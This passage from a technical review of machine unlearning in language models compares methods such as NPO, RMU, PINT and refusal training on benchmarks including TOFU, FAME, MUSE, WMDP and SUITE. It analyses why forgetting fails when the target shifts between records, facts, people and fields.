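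| Retrained reference | 29.2 | 86.3 | 31.3 | 83.6 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.7 | 92.5 | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 34.7 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Gradient difference | 63.8 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 75.3 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 38.1 | 75.2 | 64.6 | 63.8 |
| Training to refuse | 0.1 | 92.3 | 65.4 | 89.8 |

Training to refuse lowered the score for forgotten people from 79.5 to 0.10, far below the reference's 29.2. The reference gives wrong answers that repeat much of the correct wording, as it did with Monica Hughes's date of birth, while a refusal repeats almost none of it. The score of 0.10 therefore means that the model has stopped answering, so it is easy to tell apart from the reference.

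Membership inference could still identify the forgotten people after refusal training. It scored 0.911, compared with 0.935 before unlearning and 0.499 for the reference (0.5 is chance). Refusal training does not directly suppress the old answers, so their probability may still be unusually high, and the refusals themselves can reveal whom the model was trained to forget. The model's score on unseen people fell from 29.0 to 19.7, so it probably refused some questions about them too, but not enough to hide whom it had been trained on.

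With single facts, the same method left a score of 65.4, more than twice the reference's 31.3. The model apparently still answered most of the questions it should have refused. Membership inference scored 0.917, up slightly from 0.903 before unlearning.

The KL variant of gradient ascent also did worse on single facts than on whole people. When the targets were people, it brought the model's results on them close to the reference while preserving most of its knowledge of the others, but with single facts it damaged forgotten and kept facts equally. Gradient difference showed a similar pattern but produced less forgetting at both levels.

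However, some of the single-fact results look wrong. Plain fine-tuning raised the 1B model's score on the unseen test facts from 31.2 to 47.4, and gradient difference raised it to 43.4. Neither method should have trained on those facts, and the reference, which trained on the retain set for five passes, scored only 31.4. These runs may have divided the facts differently from the evaluation, which would also explain why the scores for forgotten and kept facts moved together. The KL runs could have the same error without a higher test score, because their retain term only holds the model's predictions in place. Refusal training shows no sign of the problem, so it is the most reliable comparison on this model.

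### A weaker contrast on the larger model

The 3B model had learned the answers less well, scoring 49.2 on the forget set of people and 47.6 on the forget set of facts before unlearning, so there was less to remove. To make the two models comparable, the next table shows what percentage of the gap between the original model and the reference each method closed. A value of 100 matches the reference, and a higher value overshoots it.

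| Method | 1B, people | 1B, facts | 3B, people | 3B, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | −4 | −12 | 30 | 45 |
| Gradient ascent | 89 | 156 | −3 | −1 |
| Gradient difference | 31 | 5 | 44 | 47 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL retain term | 82 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| Training to refuse | 158 | 29 | 84 | 45 |

On the 3B model, gradient difference and the KL variant worked about equally well for people and for single facts. Only refusal training did clearly worse on facts, scoring 39.5 compared with 32.4 for people. The references scored 29.6 and 29.2.

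Even this difference is doubtful. For single facts on the 3B model, Savelli and colleagues report the same four scores for refusal training and plain fine-tuning: 39.5 on forgotten facts, 47.8 on kept facts, 30.2 on unseen facts and 0.829 on membership inference. Two procedures this different are unlikely to match on all four, so one row may be a copying error. If the 39.5 belongs to plain fine-tuning, the 3B results provide no evidence that single facts are harder to remove than people.

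The effect of gradient ascent depended more on model size than on level. Gradient ascent ruined the 1B model at both levels and hardly changed the 3B model at either. FAME therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that refusal training that stopped a small model from answering questions about whole people mostly failed to do so for selected facts.

### PINT, from poisoned records to hazardous fields

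FAME covers only two neighbouring levels. *Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) compares seven methods on a much wider range of targets, from single training sequences to fields of hazardous knowledge. The three researchers developed one of the methods, PINT, so their results need independent confirmation. Pawelczyk also helped develop the poison test on which PINT has its largest lead.

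PINT tries to make the model's internal representation of a forget text uninformative about the next token. For each of $m$ tokens to be forgotten, let $x_i$ be the token and $z_i$ the representation in the final layer just before it. PINT measures how strongly the two depend on each other with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC):

$$\text{HSIC} = \frac{1}{m^2}\,\text{tr}(KHLH), \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad L_{ij} = \mathbf{1}[x_i = x_j]$$

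The matrix $K$ records which representations are similar, $L$ records which tokens are the same, and $H$ subtracts the averages. HSIC is high if similar representations tend to precede the same token.

Suppose two of four positions are followed by "florist" and two by "actor". HSIC is 0.25 if the two "florist" representations coincide, the two "actor" representations coincide, and the pairs are far apart. If each pair instead contains one "florist" and one "actor" representation, HSIC is 0, because knowing the pair no longer helps to predict the occupation. HSIC is also 0 if all four representations coincide, which is the state RMU is designed to produce. PINT allows representations to remain distinct as long as they don't reveal the next token.

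The complete loss is

$$L_{\text{PINT}} = \lambda\,\text{HSIC} + L_r$$

where $L_r$ keeps the final-layer representations of retain texts close to those of the original model.

Shkabrii and colleagues also prove a link between HSIC and verbatim memorization. Let $M$ be the share of forgotten tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the true preceding text, and $M_\perp$ the share it would get right if the next tokens were drawn at random from the forget set. Then

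$$M - M_\perp \le C_\theta \sqrt{\text{HSIC}}$$

The factor $C_\theta$ depends on the model and can grow during unlearning, so reducing HSIC does not guarantee that the bound will fall. In the reported experiments, the bound always stayed below its initial value. But $M$ counts only the model's top prediction for the exact wording in the forget set, so the theorem does not cover paraphrases or answers that appear only after repeated sampling.

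The comparison has eight settings, counting the three sizes of TOFU separately. The second column of the table shows which of the four levels is closest to each setting.

| Setting | Level | Model | Forget set | Forgetting target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian poisons | Example | OLMo 2, 2.7B | 48 training sequences with added noise | A statistical test cannot detect the noise |
| TOFU, three sizes | Entity | Llama 3.2 1B | 2, 10 or 20 invented authors | Answers overlap with the correct ones no more than the reference's do |
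| *MUSE*, news | Statement | Llama 2 7B | 889 BBC articles | Answers about the articles are no better than the reference's |
| *MUSE*, books | Statement | ICLM 7B | Four Harry Potter novels | Answers about the novels are no better than the reference's |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Domain | Zephyr 7B | Papers from PubMed | 25% on four-option questions |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Domain | Zephyr 7B | Passages from GitHub | 25% on four-option questions |

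Shkabrii and colleagues ran the seven methods with about 2,400 combinations of settings in total, using roughly 2,000 GPU-hours. For each method, they recorded the most usefulness it could preserve at every degree of forgetting and calculated the area under the resulting curve. An area of 1 means the method reached the forgetting target without losing any usefulness. A method that lost none up to the halfway point but could forget no further would score 0.5.

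PINT's average area was 0.95, and no other method exceeded 0.90. PINT was the best or within 1% of the best in six of the eight settings, but at least one older method beat it by more than 1% in the other two.

PINT's lead was largest for the Gaussian poisons, where the target is the trace left by individual training sequences. It made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the original model's usefulness, compared with 63% for the best older method. Usefulness here is the original model's perplexity divided by the unlearned model's, and perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. PINT therefore raised perplexity by about 10%, and the best older method raised it by nearly 60%. The 48 sequences came from the last tenth of training, when poisons leave the strongest trace, so the result may not hold for sequences seen earlier.

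On news articles, the ranking of methods depends on whether the target is the articles' wording or their content. No method made the model answer questions about the articles as poorly as the reference model while keeping more than two-thirds of the original model's usefulness. When the target was verbatim reproduction, PINT matched the reference model and kept 91% of the original's usefulness. Even gradient ascent, the crudest method, kept 83%, while RMU kept 68%.

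On TOFU, models unlearned with NPO and UNDIAL scored higher on usefulness than the original model. The retain loss in both methods trains on answers that are also in TOFU's test of usefulness, so Shkabrii and colleagues capped the score at the original model's level. PINT's replies were sometimes very close to those of a reference model without the data. For example, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents are a florist and a game developer in TOFU. The reference model's answer was a doctor and a military officer, and the answer after PINT was an actor and a professor of literature. On the largest forget set, however, PINT sometimes produced gibberish at a setting that matched the reference fairly closely, and it mostly gave empty answers at a stronger setting.

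For hazardous knowledge, they also tested PINT on Llama 3 70B. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 53.0% to 27.6%, while the MMLU score fell by only 0.2 percentage points. This shows that PINT works at that size, but they did not report other methods on this model, so there is no evidence that it works better than the alternatives there.

The WMDP comparison may put RMU at a disadvantage. The retain sets covered general biology and computer science, although Li and colleagues had found that the early version of RMU worked better with unrelated text. The comparison of areas also assumes that a developer can find each method's best settings, which requires the same tests used for the evaluation.

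### Forgetting an occupation but not a degree

Besides the eight settings, Shkabrii and colleagues ran a test called bioS, in which a model has to forget one fact about a person and keep another. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on data about 1,024 invented people, each with one of eight occupations and one of eight university majors, assigned so that neither could be inferred from the other. The model then had to forget the occupations of 256 people but keep their majors.

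RMU and PINT both reduced accuracy on the occupations to about 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing. But RMU also reduced accuracy on the majors from 99% to 19%, whereas PINT kept it at 97%. Tuning RMU over different layers and settings did not eliminate this difference. A developer who tested only the occupations would have rated the two methods equally.

PINT succeeded in bioS but might not succeed in FAME. All the forget questions in bioS ask about occupations and all the retain questions ask about majors, so the model can separate them by topic. It might have stopped answering occupation questions about everyone, including the 768 people whose occupations it was not meant to forget. The test would not detect this, because it measures usefulness only with questions about the majors of the 256 people in the forget set. FAME has facts on every topic in both the forget set and the retain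 set, so a model cannot succeed there by refusing a whole topic.

### Authors, news and novels

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, introduced SimNPO and compared it with older methods on TOFU and both parts of *MUSE*. Like the PINT team, they were testing their own method. SimNPO replaces the probability ratio in NPO with the probability per token:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)\right]$$

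Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and the formula leaves out an optional margin that they usually set to zero.

The TOFU results in the next table are for ten forgotten authors. Higher forget quality is better. The MUSE columns measure, from 0 to 100, how much text the model reproduces or how well it answers questions about that text.

| Method | TOFU, forget quality | TOFU, usefulness | News, wording of forgotten articles | News, facts from forgotten articles | News, facts to keep | Books, facts to keep |
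|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 58.3 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 67.0 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 20.8 | 33.3 | 53.8 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.56 | 4.9 | 31.3 | 28.2 | 0.1 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 2.5 | 56.9 | 37.6 | 23.7 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 2.3 | 44.8 | 39.7 | 48.3 |

NPO and SimNPO did much better than gradient difference on TOFU. On news, gradient difference came closest to the reference on facts from the forgotten articles, but the model lost almost half of what it should have kept. On books, gradient difference removed nearly all the knowledge the model should have kept. Gradient difference had scored almost the same as NPO for usefulness on TOFU, so a developer who saw only those results would not have expected such losses.

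In a single run on the news articles, NPO almost eliminated verbatim reproduction, but the model still scored 56.9 on questions about them, only six points lower than before. Both tests used the same model and articles, so these can't explain the difference. The tests did differ in form, since the model had to continue a passage in one and answer questions in the other. Shkabrii and colleagues also found that facts from these articles were harder to remove than their wording.

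### Two rankings of the same models

OpenUnlearning provides software for TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, but Dorna and colleagues ranked unlearning methods only on TOFU. Their ranking therefore can't tell us how methods compare across levels, though it shows how much a ranking can change when the data and models stay the same.

Eight methods were scored on forgetting, privacy and usefulness. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles the reference under four membership inference tests. The three scores were combined with a harmonic mean, which is low if any one score is low. A second ranking left out privacy.

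| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Rank with privacy | Rank without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 4 (tied) | 2 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 4 (tied) | 4 |
| Training to refuse | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 4 (tied) | 8 |
| Training to refuse with DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 7 | 3 |
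| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |

AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible false answers that it wrote itself.

Gradient difference moves from last place to first when the ranking leaves out privacy, and SimNPO falls from first to sixth. The retrained reference has a forgetting score of 0.31, so a method that scores much higher has removed more than retraining would. SimNPO's forgetting score is almost the same as the reference's, while gradient difference's is far higher. Without privacy, the reference would get a combined score of about 0.47, and six of the eight methods would beat it. A ranking without privacy therefore favors methods that forget too much, which may be acceptable for hazardous knowledge but is wrong for an example-level request.

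Dorna and colleagues' method of choosing settings probably made the reversal sharper. They gave each method 27 trials and kept the version that best combined forgetting and usefulness. They left privacy out of this choice because developers normally have no retrained reference for measuring it. For gradient difference, this favoured an extreme version that then failed on privacy. A gentler version might have ranked higher, so the method's last place is partly a result of the selection. Shkabrii and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the whole range of settings.

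### What else changes with the level

TOFU and WMDP differ in many ways besides the level of the request. In the PINT experiments, the TOFU model has a billion parameters and was recently fine-tuned on short questions and answers about the authors. The WMDP model has seven billion parameters and acquired its knowledge of biology in general training, from a wide variety of texts. The forget set consists of answers in TOFU and scientific papers in WMDP, and the test uses open questions in TOFU and multiple choice in WMDP. PINT also updated all the transformer layers on TOFU but only parts of three layers on WMDP.

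Several of these factors affect unlearning even when the level stays the same. When Fan and colleagues split the TOFU forget set by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 for the shorter half and 0.81 for the longer half. Its forget quality was almost zero for facts the model had memorized strongly. The choice of forget set also matters. In tests by Ma and colleagues, NPO went from best to worst when they replaced the original question-answer pairs with self-made ones. So if a method works on TOFU but fails on WMDP, the cause could be the level, the length of the texts, how well the model had learned them, or how well the forget set covers the target.

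FAME removes most of these alternatives because it uses the same people, question format, base models and algorithms for both requests, and all the knowledge comes from fine-tuning. But it compares only two levels, on two small models and with invented people, and some of its figures are questionable. It cannot show how a method for removing a person would perform on a field such as virology.

A comparison of all four levels would need one model trained on an invented world in which the same facts appear in several records, people have facts in common, and each subject involves many people. Researchers could then try to remove a record, a fact, a person or a subject from the model, using forget sets of similar size and style. Because they would control the training corpus, they could also train a reference model without the relevant data for each removal.

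## Why a method fails when the level changes

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from studies that vary one part of the task at a time, such as how much of the target the forget set covers or how closely the retained facts are related to the target. These studies suggest four causes of failure: incomplete forget sets, targets that include some facts about an entity but not others, updates that change several facts at once, and knowledge that the model learned from many repetitions.

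### A forget set that covers only part of the target

For a request to delete one training record, the forget set is the whole target. For a person or a field, it is a sample. If the forget set covers a share $w$ of the target set, the average forget loss over the target is

$$L_{\text{target}} = w\,L_{\text{listed}} + (1-w)\,L_{\text{unlisted}}$$

The algorithm trains only on the items listed in the forget set. Once NPO has made those items improbable, its updates fade, even if the model retains the rest of the target. Suppose a forget set covers 40% of the facts a model has learned about a person, and the updates affect nothing else. The model then fails every question in the forget set but retains the other 60%.

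*From Anchors to Supervision* builds forget sets differently but confirms what Ma and colleagues found about coverage. Its main experiments required high coverage, for example at least 90%. Relaxing that requirement made the model forget less about the target and hardly changed its knowledge of neighbours, so using a less complete forget set had little benefit in these tests.

At the statement level, the forget set can be missing other questions about the same fact. In SciUnlearn, Olmo failed many questions in the forget set but answered new questions about the same claims almost as well as before unlearning.

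Coverage can't be the whole explanation. RMU brought models close to chance on WMDP, even though a few thousand papers cover a much smaller share of biosecurity than 20 question-answer pairs cover of an invented author. Forgetting can spread well beyond a small sample if the changes that remove the listed items also remove unlisted ones. Whether the changes also remove unlisted items, or facts the model should keep, depends on how the model processes them and the listed items.

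### A border inside one entity

A model can meet a request to forget a whole person by failing every question that contains her name, but this shortcut removes too much when the request covers only some facts about her. In FAME, refusal training worked on whole people, but a small model trained this way still answered most questions about the facts selected for removal.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues study such borders with a dataset called SUITE. It has four topics that a model should forget: the 1986 Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. For Jobs and Spears, the model should forget the sensitive details but keep everything else it knows about them.

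Each topic has 25 facts, and SUITE tests each fact with three types of question. A direct question names the topic, such as how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart. A reverse question gives the answer and asks for the topic, such as which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question omits the name, so the model must infer the event, such as how many seconds into the flight the disaster of January 1986 occurred. Direct and reverse questions appear in training and testing, in different wordings, while indirect questions appear only in testing. Each question has 15 variants, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no answer reveals it.

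The retained facts range from closely to distantly related to the topic. The closest concern the shuttle itself, such as the year of its first flight. More distant ones concern the shuttle Columbia, other accidents and other space missions. Separate questions test whether the model reacts to wording instead of meaning. Some copy the form of the forget questions, such as how many seconds after the starting gun Usain Bolt finished the 100 metres. Others reuse their words, such as a question about the depth of the Challenger Deep, the deepest known point of the seabed.

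Peleg and colleagues first trained Llama 3.2 3B on a narrower dataset, modelled on an earlier benchmark. It contained only direct questions about the disaster and questions about related topics that the model was meant to retain. The table shows the percentage of facts meant to be retained that the model still knew afterwards. JensUn trains the model to refuse, PDU balances forgetting and retaining as a constrained optimization problem, and JensUn++ is the team's own method.

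| Method | Other facts about the shuttle | Similar wording | Shared words | Distant topics | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 44.0 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 47.6 | 86.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 6.0 | 42.0 | 18.8 | 64.0 |
| NPO | 16.0 | 26.0 | 58.0 | 38.0 | 85.0 |
| PDU | 12.0 | 20.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 | 87.0 |
| RMU | 0.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 |
| JensUn | 0.0 | 24.0 | 64.0 | 43.2 | 88.0 |
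| JensUn++ | 0.0 | 36.0 | 70.0 | 43.2 | 87.0 |

General knowledge survived under every method except gradient difference, but four of the six methods removed all of the model's knowledge of the rest of the shuttle's history. A developer who tested only general knowledge would have missed this loss.

RMU removed other facts about the shuttle that it should have kept, but it didn't remove the facts about the disaster, which the model still revealed when asked in reverse. Training on the full SUITE data barely helped. With this training, direct questions revealed only two of the 25 facts (8%), but reverse questions revealed 24 (96%). Direct and indirect questions together revealed 68%.

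The results on questions with shared words suggest an explanation. After the narrower training, RMU disrupted the model's answers when "Challenger" was capitalized, but not when it was in lower case. Asked which letter is the first to appear twice in "Challenger", the model repeated the word "Answer". A reverse question about the disaster doesn't contain the name, so it would not trigger this disruption. The missing name can't fully explain the later failure, because the full SUITE data include reverse questions in the forget set and harmless uses of the word in the retain set.

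### One destination for every forget text

RMU's loss offers a further explanation. Let $z_1, \dots, z_m$ be the model's internal representations at the $m$ positions to be forgotten, and $\bar z$ their average. Shkabrii and colleagues show that the forget loss has two parts:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - cu\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar z - cu\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert z_j - \bar z\rVert^2$$

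Reducing the first part moves the average towards the point $cu$. Reducing the second draws the representations of forget texts together until the later layers can no longer distinguish them. Meanwhile, RMU's retain loss keeps the representations of retain texts where they were.

These two demands conflict when a forget text and a retain text look alike to the model. Simplify RMU's update to a change $\Delta$ in one weight matrix, and let $a_f$ and $a_r$ be the inputs that the matrix receives for the two texts. The update should shift the output for the forget text by some vector $v$ without changing the output for the retain text, so $\Delta a_f = v$ and $\Delta a_r = 0$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives $\Delta(a_f - a_r) = v$, and therefore

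$$\lVert\Delta\rVert \ge \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert a_f - a_r\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector of length 1. Suppose the shift has length 20. If a virology paper and a general Wikipedia article give inputs 10 apart, the change needs a size of at least 2. If a question about the disaster and one about the shuttle's first flight give inputs only 0.5 apart, it needs a size of at least 40. So large a change would probably disturb many other texts, while a smaller one would either leave the disaster facts in place or damage the facts about the first flight.

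Sending all forget texts to one point may therefore suit a broad field better than a few facts. Most texts that resemble a sample from the field should also be forgotten, so an imprecise change helps, whereas many of the texts most similar to a few facts should be kept. This is an inference from the loss, not an experimental finding. Other differences between WMDP and SUITE could also explain the contrast. The WMDP runs used a larger model, forget sets of long papers, and tests with multiple-choice questions, whereas SUITE uses short questions and open answers.

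Shkabrii and colleagues' bioS test fits the inference, although RMU failed in the opposite direction there, removing most of the university majors along with the targeted occupations. This happened even though the retain set included questions about the majors of 128 of the 256 people in the forget set. An occupation question and a major question about the same person share little besides the name, so a change that responds to the name would affect both. That would be the right outcome if the request were to remove everything about the person.

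### When one update changes several facts

Forgetting can conflict with retaining in any method that changes weights shared by several facts, not just in RMU, because the change can also damage facts the model should retain. A short calculation shows which facts are most at risk.

Let $\ell_f$ be the ordinary training loss on a fact to be forgotten and $\ell_r$ the loss on a fact to be kept, with gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$. Gradient ascent moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \eta g_f$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on the retained fact changes by approximately the slope in that direction:

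$$\ell_r(\theta + \eta g_f) - \ell_r(\theta) \approx \eta\, g_r \cdot g_f$$

If the dot product is positive, the step that removes one fact also weakens the other. If it is zero, the retained fact is safe for the moment. With a retain loss computed on some third fact $s$, the change becomes

$$\Delta \ell_r \approx \eta\left(g_r \cdot g_f - \lambda\, g_r \cdot g_s\right)$$

A retain example therefore protects another fact only as far as their gradients align.

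This invented example uses a model with only three weights. The model should forget how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart (gradient $g_f = (3, 1, 0)$). It should keep the year of the shuttle's first flight ($g_r = (2, 2, 0)$) and the year of Julius Caesar's assassination ($g_u = (0.2, 0, 1)$). A possible retain example is the number of missions the shuttle flew ($g_s = (1, 2, 0)$). The table shows how much one step with $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$ raises each loss.

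| Training step | Seconds to break-up (forget) | First flight (keep) | Caesar (keep) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget fact only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Forget fact, with Caesar as retain data | 0.94 | 0.76 | −0.04 |
| Forget fact, with number of missions as retain data | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the first step cuts the probability of the correct year by 55% for the shuttle's first flight but by only 6% for Caesar's death. Adding the fact about Caesar to the retain data does almost nothing to protect knowledge about the shuttle. Adding another fact about the shuttle protects it much more, but also halves the forgetting of the target.

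Gradient surgery addresses the conflict by removing the component of the forget update that would raise the retained loss. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $g_f$ and $g_r$, the share of the forgetting that remains is $1 - \cos^2\varphi$. In the example, protecting the Caesar fact leaves 97% of the forgetting, while protecting the first flight leaves 20%. Zhou et al. (2025), in *Efficient Utility-Preserving Machine Unlearning with Implicit Gradient Surgery*, approximate such a correction with a single backward pass and report better trade-offs than earlier methods. But surgery can't remove a fact whose gradient points in almost the same direction as the gradient of a fact the model has to keep.

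The calculation also explains when forgetting spreads to target facts that the forget set leaves out. For such a fact $t$, the loss rises by about $\eta\, g_t \cdot g_f$. The same kind of gradient overlap can therefore remove unlisted target facts and damage neighbouring facts that should be kept. A small sample can work for a field if its gradients align with those of the rest of the field but not with those of most other knowledge. Within an entity, the facts to keep may align with the forget set as strongly as the missing target facts do.

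The approximation holds only for small steps. After hundreds of steps the gradients have changed, and common optimizers rescale each weight's update, so the initial dot products are only a rough guide to the final damage.

### Similar wording or the same subject

Dot products don't predict which facts a person would consider neighbours. Choi and colleagues assumed that data about the people most closely linked to the target are the most useful retain data, an idea borrowed from research that trains models on easily confused examples. Chang and Lee tested this assumption in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?* (2025) and found that the wording of questions mattered more.

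They removed ten famous people from Llama 3 8B, and two invented TOFU authors from a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned them. If J. K. Rowling is the target, her neighbours could be other writers, such as Mark Twain, or people linked to her, such as Emma Watson. Chang and Lee added questions about unrelated people that resemble the forget questions, such as when Nelson Mandela was born. To find similar wording, they replaced names, dates and organisations with placeholders and counted the character edits needed to turn one masked question into the other:

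$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of edits}}{\text{length of the longer question}}$$

When gradient ascent, NPO, training to refuse and DPO were tuned to similar degrees of forgetting, all four reduced performance on similarly worded questions more than on the other groups of neighbours. In the test on famous people, performance on the other two groups fell by about the same amount, and it fell most on questions that combined similar wording with a related person or profession.

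Chang and Lee also asked similarly worded questions about companies, products, creative works and fictional characters. Most methods harmed performance on these questions more than on questions about humans, the opposite of what we would expect if closeness to the target were the main factor.

However, wording is hard to separate from meaning. Two questions of the form "When was X born?" also share the same kind of fact and answer. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the test questions, the similarly worded group still lost more than the rest, so sentence structure alone can't explain the damage. They also found that gradients grow faster for similarly worded questions during unlearning, but this is inconclusive because they measured only the gradients' length, and interference also depends on their direction.

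*Rethinking Benign Relearning* does report that similarly worded data align with the forgotten content in both representations and gradients, though it studies a different problem, in which harmless further training brings forgotten knowledge back. Similarly worded data brought it back even when they shared no topic with the forget set. The same calculation predicts this, since a training step that lowers the loss on a retain question also lowers it on any forgotten question with an aligned gradient. As a remedy, the paper proposes rewriting the forget questions in varied forms before unlearning, which also sped up forgetting and reduced the damage to other abilities.

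SUITE's results seem to contradict Chang and Lee. After the narrower training, every method lost a larger share of the facts about the shuttle than of those with similar wording. Under NPO, the first group fell by 64% and the second by 28%. The two studies probably differ in which facts they count as close. Emma Watson is a different person from J. K. Rowling, whereas the year of the Challenger's first flight is a fact about the shuttle named in the forget questions. The studies can both be right if unlearning does the most damage to facts about the same subject, less to facts with the same sentence form, and the least to facts that are only connected to the subject.

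### Choosing the retain set

Chang and Lee tried each of the three kinds of neighbours as retain data. On similarly worded test questions, training with similarly worded data preserved 14.7 percentage points more than the alternatives when the retain loss was the ordinary training loss, and 7.35 points more when it was the KL term. On the other kinds of neighbours, training with similarly worded data did about as well as training on those neighbours, and in many cases better.

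Other choices mattered less. When *From Anchors to Supervision* replaced its own neighbour questions with Wikipedia data, the neighbour score fell by 1.9 percentage points with ordinary retain training and by 1.3 with the KL term. In its WMDP experiments, *RA$^2$* (2026) reduced a general retain set from 500 texts to 25 while keeping the total number of examples shown to the model the same. The MMLU score was 56.6% with 500 texts and 56.0% with 25, and it rose and fell at the sizes in between. For a request as broad as biosecurity, a few general texts seem to protect general knowledge about as well as many, but this result gives little evidence about protecting the knowledge just outside the field.

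The rule for finding neighbours can also miss some of them. The historian Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence, so his Wikipedia page links to the city, but the city's page does not link back. In *Standard vs. Modular Sampling*, Bushipaka, Passaro and Cucinotta (2025) point out that a rule requiring links in both directions, such as the one Choi and colleagues used, would leave Florence out of the retain set, although unlearning Varchi's birthplace could well affect what the model knows about the city.

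Bushipaka and colleagues tested unlearning on 20 little-known people, using as retain data either the targets' directly connected neighbours, such as Florence, or people in the same profession. Gradient difference and NPO produced more forgetting with the direct neighbours but preserved more of the model's usefulness with people in the same profession. DPO produced more forgetting with people in the same profession. They conclude by recommending a mixture, but their balanced mixture improved neither forgetting nor usefulness overall, so their results give this advice little support.

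Even a good retain set doesn't settle how the model will handle a prompt that mixes knowledge to be forgotten with knowledge to be kept. Bushipaka and colleagues describe an earlier test by Thaker, Hu and colleagues, who joined a forget question and a retain question in a single query. The models tended to refuse both or answer both. Several of the same researchers later built BLUR, a benchmark for unlearning when the forget and retain sets overlap. Peleg and colleagues argue that BLUR and other existing benchmarks still don't mark the border between the two sets finely enough to distinguish real forgetting from collateral damage.

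### Sampling and the number of updates

How often an algorithm trains on each question can change the result as much as the choice of questions. Bushipaka and colleagues had 98 forget questions and 1,801 retain questions. The common practice is to pair them one to one, so each pass over the data uses the 98 forget questions and only 98 retain questions. Cyclic sampling uses all 1,801 retain questions and repeats the forget questions to match. Their own method, MELU, also repeats the forget questions, but it pairs each person's forget questions with retain questions chosen for that person. It pairs only the general-knowledge questions at random.

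When Bushipaka and colleagues tested three algorithms, one-to-one sampling had produced little forgetting under any of them after four passes, while the other two practices worked much better. But by then the model had trained on each forget question only four times with one-to-one sampling, compared with about 74 times with cyclic sampling. When they ran DPO with one-to-one sampling for 100 passes, the forgetting score rose from 0.30 before unlearning to 0.79, with no loss of usefulness. Most of the apparent advantage of the other practices may therefore come from more updates.

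The pairing itself may still help. Under DPO, MELU raised the forgetting score by 12% over cyclic sampling at the same usefulness, although the gain under NPO was small. Bushipaka and colleagues suspect that related pairs make the updates less erratic, but say they cannot explain the result. The first-order calculation does not explain the result either, because it sums the effects of all the gradients in a pass regardless of how the algorithm pairs them.

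A developer can blame the wrong cause when a method fails at a new level. If a method removes knowledge of a field after thousands of updates but fails to remove knowledge of a person after a few dozen, the number of updates may matter more than the level.

### Knowledge the model has seen many times

A fact about a celebrity may appear in thousands of training documents, compared with one for a fact about a private person. The model is then likely to assign a higher probability to the celebrity's fact and to output it for more kinds of prompts.

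High certainty slows gradient ascent at the start. Let $z$ be the score that the model gives the correct token before it turns scores into probabilities, and $p$ that token's probability. The derivative of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

so gradient ascent pushes the score down with a strength of $1 - p$. At a probability of 0.6, the push is 0.4. At 0.999, it is 0.001, or 400 times weaker. With the same number of updates, the uncertain fact may disappear while the certain one barely changes. The variety of prompts adds a second obstacle, because the forget set would have to cover more of them.

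Among the people in the study by Bushipaka and colleagues, the poet Ted Kooser was unusually hard to remove with DPO and NPO. With one-to-one sampling, he and the novelist Ann Brashares had forgetting scores below 0.10. The model had memorized the material about such hard-to-remove targets more strongly than the material about other targets. The researchers connect this to how often the knowledge occurs in training, citing *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, a 2025 paper by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach. But they measured memorization, not the number of occurrences, so their experiment does not show that repetition caused the difference. Paul and colleagues' finding about widely cited papers fits the same explanation but has a similar weakness.

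Repetition makes knowledge harder to remove, but it can still be removed. With cyclic sampling or MELU, the scores for Kooser and Brashares rose above 0.50. The Challenger disaster is among the best-known accidents in history, yet several methods removed nearly all of SUITE's facts about it once they had suitable training data.

### Better data or a better algorithm

Peleg and colleagues reran the same methods on the full SUITE training set. This set adds reverse questions to the forget set, and other facts about the shuttle, similar wordings and shared words to the retain set. The test questions stayed the same. In the table, a fact counts as known if the model revealed it in answer to any question, and the retained score is the average over all retain questions.

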